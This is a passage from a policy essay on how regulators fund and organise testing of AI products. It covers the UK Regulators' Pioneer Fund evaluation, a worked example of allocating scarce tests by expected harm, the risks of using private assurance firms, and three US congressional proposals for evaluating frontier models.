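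In September 2025 the UK government announced £2.7 million to develop regulators' AI capability (*Investment in British AI companies hits record levels*). It is unclear whether this was new money or part of the £10 million. Two of the three projects named in the announcement concern regulators' own use of AI. Ofgem, the energy regulator, would develop a tool to speed up approvals for clean energy infrastructure, and the Civil Aviation Authority would use AI to analyse accident reports. In the third project, the Office for Nuclear Regulation would help the nuclear industry use AI to manage dangerous waste, which might involve judging the industry's systems.

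About £800,000 of the £2.7 million, or 30%, seems to have gone to the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). It is using the money to build a digital library where companies can find and interpret the rules that apply to them (DRCF, 2025). The library could save a start-up some legal fees, but it will not help a regulator test a product.

The evidence is much better for the Regulators' Pioneer Fund, which since 2018 has paid regulators and local authorities to try new ways of regulating. The fund covers many technologies besides AI and aims to help companies bring products to market sooner. Its third round offered up to £12 million to 24 projects, or £500,000 each on average. Nine projects lasted eight months, and 15 lasted 12 to 18 months. The projects had to spend the money within fixed financial years, and the fund paid them in arrears.

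DSIT, the department that runs the fund, commissioned the National Centre for Social Research to evaluate the third round and published the results in May 2026. Kotecha, Link and Stevens (2025) drew on 99 interviews and other qualitative activities for *Evaluation of the Regulators’ Pioneer Fund (Round 3)*. They spoke to the leaders of all 24 projects, to businesses and to regulators that had not taken part, and to leaders of first-round projects to look for longer-term effects. They turned the fund's aims into six claims, including that it made regulators more capable, and judged how far the evidence supported each. There was no control group, so the findings depend on judgement about what would have happened without the money.

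The evaluators found strong evidence that the grants made regulators more willing and able to support innovation, but few signs that this change spread beyond the project teams. Regulators worked well together during the projects, but there was limited evidence that these partnerships changed their practices outside the projects. Project leaders consistently said that the funding had made the work possible, though as grant recipients they had a reason to praise it.

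It is harder to tell whether skills lasted after the money ended. The published summary, DSIT's *Regulators' Pioneer Fund round 3 final evaluation report* (2026), has no figures for how many specialists stayed or how many regulators continued the work from their own budgets. If only the project team learned something new and then broke up, the regulator probably lost much of what it had gained. Contractors did some of the technical work and would have taken their experience with them.

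The timetable made it hard to build a lasting team. The fund notified winners in November 2022, and those with short projects had five weeks, including the run-up to Christmas, to recruit staff and find partners. Some relied on existing staff and contacts because their hiring procedures were slow or rigid. Longer projects had up to ten months to prepare, but some lost staff and partners while they waited. Some first-time applicants also struggled with the language of the application form and a summer deadline. These conditions favour the regulators that need help least, those that already have spare staff and experienced bid writers.

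A review led by the government's chief scientific adviser had recommended steadier money for the Regulators' Pioneer Fund and several chances to apply each year. But the fourth round was smaller, at £5.5 million (Quinn, *UK Gov Funding to Cut Red Tape for Fast-tracked Innovation*), and again had a single summer deadline, 31 July 2025 (UK government, *Regulators' Pioneer Fund Round 4*, 2025).

Short grants would work better for things that keep their value when people leave. The medical-device regulator could use one to pay radiologists to label several hundred X-rays, then test new products on the same images for years. Paying an engineer for eight months is a worse use of the money unless the regulator has a permanent post for that person afterwards.

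### Who gets a test when there are too few?

Even a team with steady funding has to choose between requests. In the following illustration, all the numbers are invented. A team of 20 evaluators works in pairs, and each test takes four months. Each of the ten pairs can therefore complete three tests a year, which makes 30 in total. Ten regulators share the team:

- Two large regulators each want 12 tests, four of which concern serious harm. They can pay for all 12.
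- Three medium-sized regulators each want six tests, four of which concern serious harm. They can pay for two.
- Five small regulators each want three tests, two of which concern serious harm. They cannot pay for any.

Together they want 57 tests, 30 of which concern serious harm. The table shows how many tests each group gets if every regulator sends its most serious requests first.

| Rule | Two large regulators | Three medium-sized regulators | Five small regulators | Serious requests tested |
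|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment per job | 24 | 6 | 0 | 14 of 30 |
| Equal shares | 6 | 9 | 15 | 25 of 30 |
| Ranking by expected harm | 8 | 12 | 10 | 30 of 30 |

When regulators pay per job, the large ones use 16 of the team's 30 tests on less serious matters and the small ones get none. Dividing the tests equally works surprisingly well, partly because the small regulators have enough requests to use their share. If they had only one request each, ten tests would go unused unless the team gave them to someone else.

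Ranking comes out best because the example assumes that the team knows which requests are serious. In practice it would have to estimate the expected harm, which is the chance that a product is faulty multiplied by the harm it would do if it were. Suppose hospitals use the X-ray system on 20,000 patients with collapsed lungs a year. If there is a 10% chance that it has a fault, and the fault would make it miss an extra 5% of cases, the expected harm is

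0.10 × 0.05 × 20,000 = 100 missed collapsed lungs.

Suppose also that a lender's software handles 50,000 applications a year from ethnic minorities. If there is a 30% chance that it is biased, and the bias would cause it to wrongly reject 8% of them, the expected harm is

0.30 × 0.08 × 50,000 = 1,200 wrongly rejected loans.

The X-ray system should be tested first only if one missed collapsed lung is worse than 12 wrongly rejected loans. Most people would probably say it is, but that is a moral judgement, and an engineer has no special authority to make it. The 10% and 30% figures are also guesses until somebody runs the tests.

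The ranking should also depend on what the regulator can do with the result. A test prevents no harm if the regulator has no power over the product, or if the manufacturer replaces the product before the test ends. A somewhat less dangerous product may deserve to be tested first if the regulator can act on the result immediately.

If the ranking replaced more than five of the 30 serious requests with minor ones, it would do worse than equal shares. The team could reduce this risk by guaranteeing every regulator two tests and ranking the remaining requests for the other ten places. In this example, the combined rule would still cover all 30 serious requests if the ranking were good, and would limit the damage from a bad ranking to ten tests. The guarantee would also protect a small regulator whose concerns are hard to express in numbers.

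A board with members from all ten regulators could rank the requests and publish its reasons, leaving out details that would alert a company under investigation. Ministers would be a poor choice, because some requests may concern their own departments' software. The team would also have to help small regulators prepare their requests, since a regulator with no engineers cannot easily estimate how likely a product is to fail.

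Staggering the tests would also let the team take urgent cases sooner. If all ten pairs started their tests on the same day, a regulator with an emergency could wait four months for a free pair. If they started at even intervals, a pair would become free about every 12 days, and the team could assign it to the emergency without abandoning a test halfway through.

### Buying tests from private companies

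The main alternative to a public team is to buy tests from private companies, which the British government calls AI assurance. In September 2025 it announced an £11 million fund to develop new ways of checking AI systems, about four times what it announced for regulators' AI capability on the same day. The fund supports research, prototypes and pilot projects in the government's eight priority industries, according to OECD.AI's *UK AI Assurance Innovation Fund* (2026). The government also wants to create a profession of AI assurers with a code of ethics and eventually certification.

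A better supply of tools and trained testers could help regulators, but the fund does not pay for the tests they need. The OECD listed the fund as active in July 2026. No regulator seems to have publicly relied on a test that resulted from it.

Private companies can offer higher salaries than a regulator and can hire during a government recruitment freeze. A regulator that buys tests from them can switch suppliers if the work is poor, and it pays only for the tests it orders. A permanent team of 20 people costs £2 million a year whether or not anyone needs it. If a private company charged £100,000 per test, buying would be cheaper than keeping the team only for fewer than 20 tests a year.

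The *Trahan-Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026), from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office, makes a similar case for private evaluators of advanced AI models, calling them "inherently more agile than a federal regulator". "Inherently" goes too far, because a public laboratory that already knows a system can work quickly, as Volpe did with the aviation inspectors' software. But many regulators would have to hire for months before they could start, and a private company might already have the right people.

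The main argument against private testers is that they need repeat business. If manufacturers choose who tests their products, a strict tester may lose customers to a lenient one. This conflict of interest is weaker when the regulator chooses and pays the tester, but the tester may still want other work from the manufacturer. Regulators would have to ask about such contracts before every test.

The regulator may also have no power over the tester. Pink Sheet's *AI Assurance Lab Concept Leaves Potential Regulatory Gap* reports that Troy Tazbaz, then head of the FDA's Digital Health Center of Excellence, said the agency lacked authority to regulate the assurance laboratories it was considering for medical AI. Developers would have used these laboratories to check their models before applying for FDA approval. The FDA could presumably give little weight to a report that looked unreliable. But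 without power over the laboratory, it might struggle to find out how staff chose the test images or whether they had left out bad results.

A regulator could partly solve this by repeating a random sample of the tests. Suppose a laboratory produced 50 reports and ten were seriously wrong. If the regulator repeated five tests chosen at random, it would have about a 69% chance of picking at least one of the bad ones. At £100,000 each, the five repeats would add 10% to the cost of the original 50. Reusing the labelled data would make them cheaper, but the regulator would still need its own evaluators or a second company to run them.

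Private testing therefore works best for routine work with a clear standard, such as measuring error rates on images that the regulator keeps secret. It is riskier for investigations in which the question keeps changing or the manufacturer is one of the tester's largest customers.

### Three American proposals

Members of Congress disagree about whether public or private evaluators should test the most advanced AI models. By early December 2026 they had produced three serious proposals, none of which was law. All three would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

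| Proposal | Who would evaluate | Who would pay | Could sector regulators use the results? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, as revised by Representative Lori Trahan | Private "independent verification organisations" | Unclear; probably developers, at least in part | Unclear; the reports might be confidential |
| MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff | Private "independent verification organisations" | Unclear | Unclear |
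| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from three House members | Government staff placed inside AI companies | Unclear; probably taxpayers, unless the regulator charged fees | Unclear, but the government would hold the results |

An earlier version of the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, would have used two kinds of private evaluator. Policy Gradients, a newsletter that supports the bill, says a licensed organisation would assess whether a very large developer's safety plan was adequate. An auditor would then certify that the developer was following it. The developer would have to bring in the auditor and would presumably pay for the audit, which would create the same conflict of interest as in private testing of medical devices.

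The July bill grew out of a longer draft, the Great American AI Act, which had a clearer plan for public money. According to the Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte's *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*, the draft would have authorised $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029 for the centre now called CAISSI and also let it charge fees. The annual sum is ten times the centre's reported budget, though Congress would still have had to approve the spending separately. It is unclear whether the revised FRONTIER Act includes any of this money.

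The SAFE AI Act would need more government evaluators than the other two because its evaluators would test models before companies used them internally or released them. The sponsors' announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), mentions civil penalties for companies that break the rules but no budget for the evaluators. Penalties would be an unreliable way to fund the evaluators, since the income would fall if companies obeyed the law.

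The SAFE AI Act would probably give sector regulators the best chance of seeing test results, because a government agency can share findings with another agency more easily than a private company can. But the evaluators would answer to the Commerce Department, where CAISSI's staff already face pressure from the White House. The FDA would also need an agreement or a legal right to get the results in time.

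Under the other two proposals, private organizations would hold the evidence first. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have exempted assessment reports from freedom-of-information requests, according to PolicyRisk's *HR9925*. That exemption alone would not stop the Commerce Department from passing a report to the FDA, but the FDA could not look it up the way the Federal Trade Commission looked up NIST's face recognition results.

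The Great American AI Act would have let state attorneys general choose to receive all non-public information from audits and verification, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan. Congress could give federal sector regulators the same right in any of the three proposals. The FDA would learn little about an X-ray system from a report on a developer's plan for preventing catastrophes, but it could use a test that found a weakness in the underlying model to decide which medical products to examine first.
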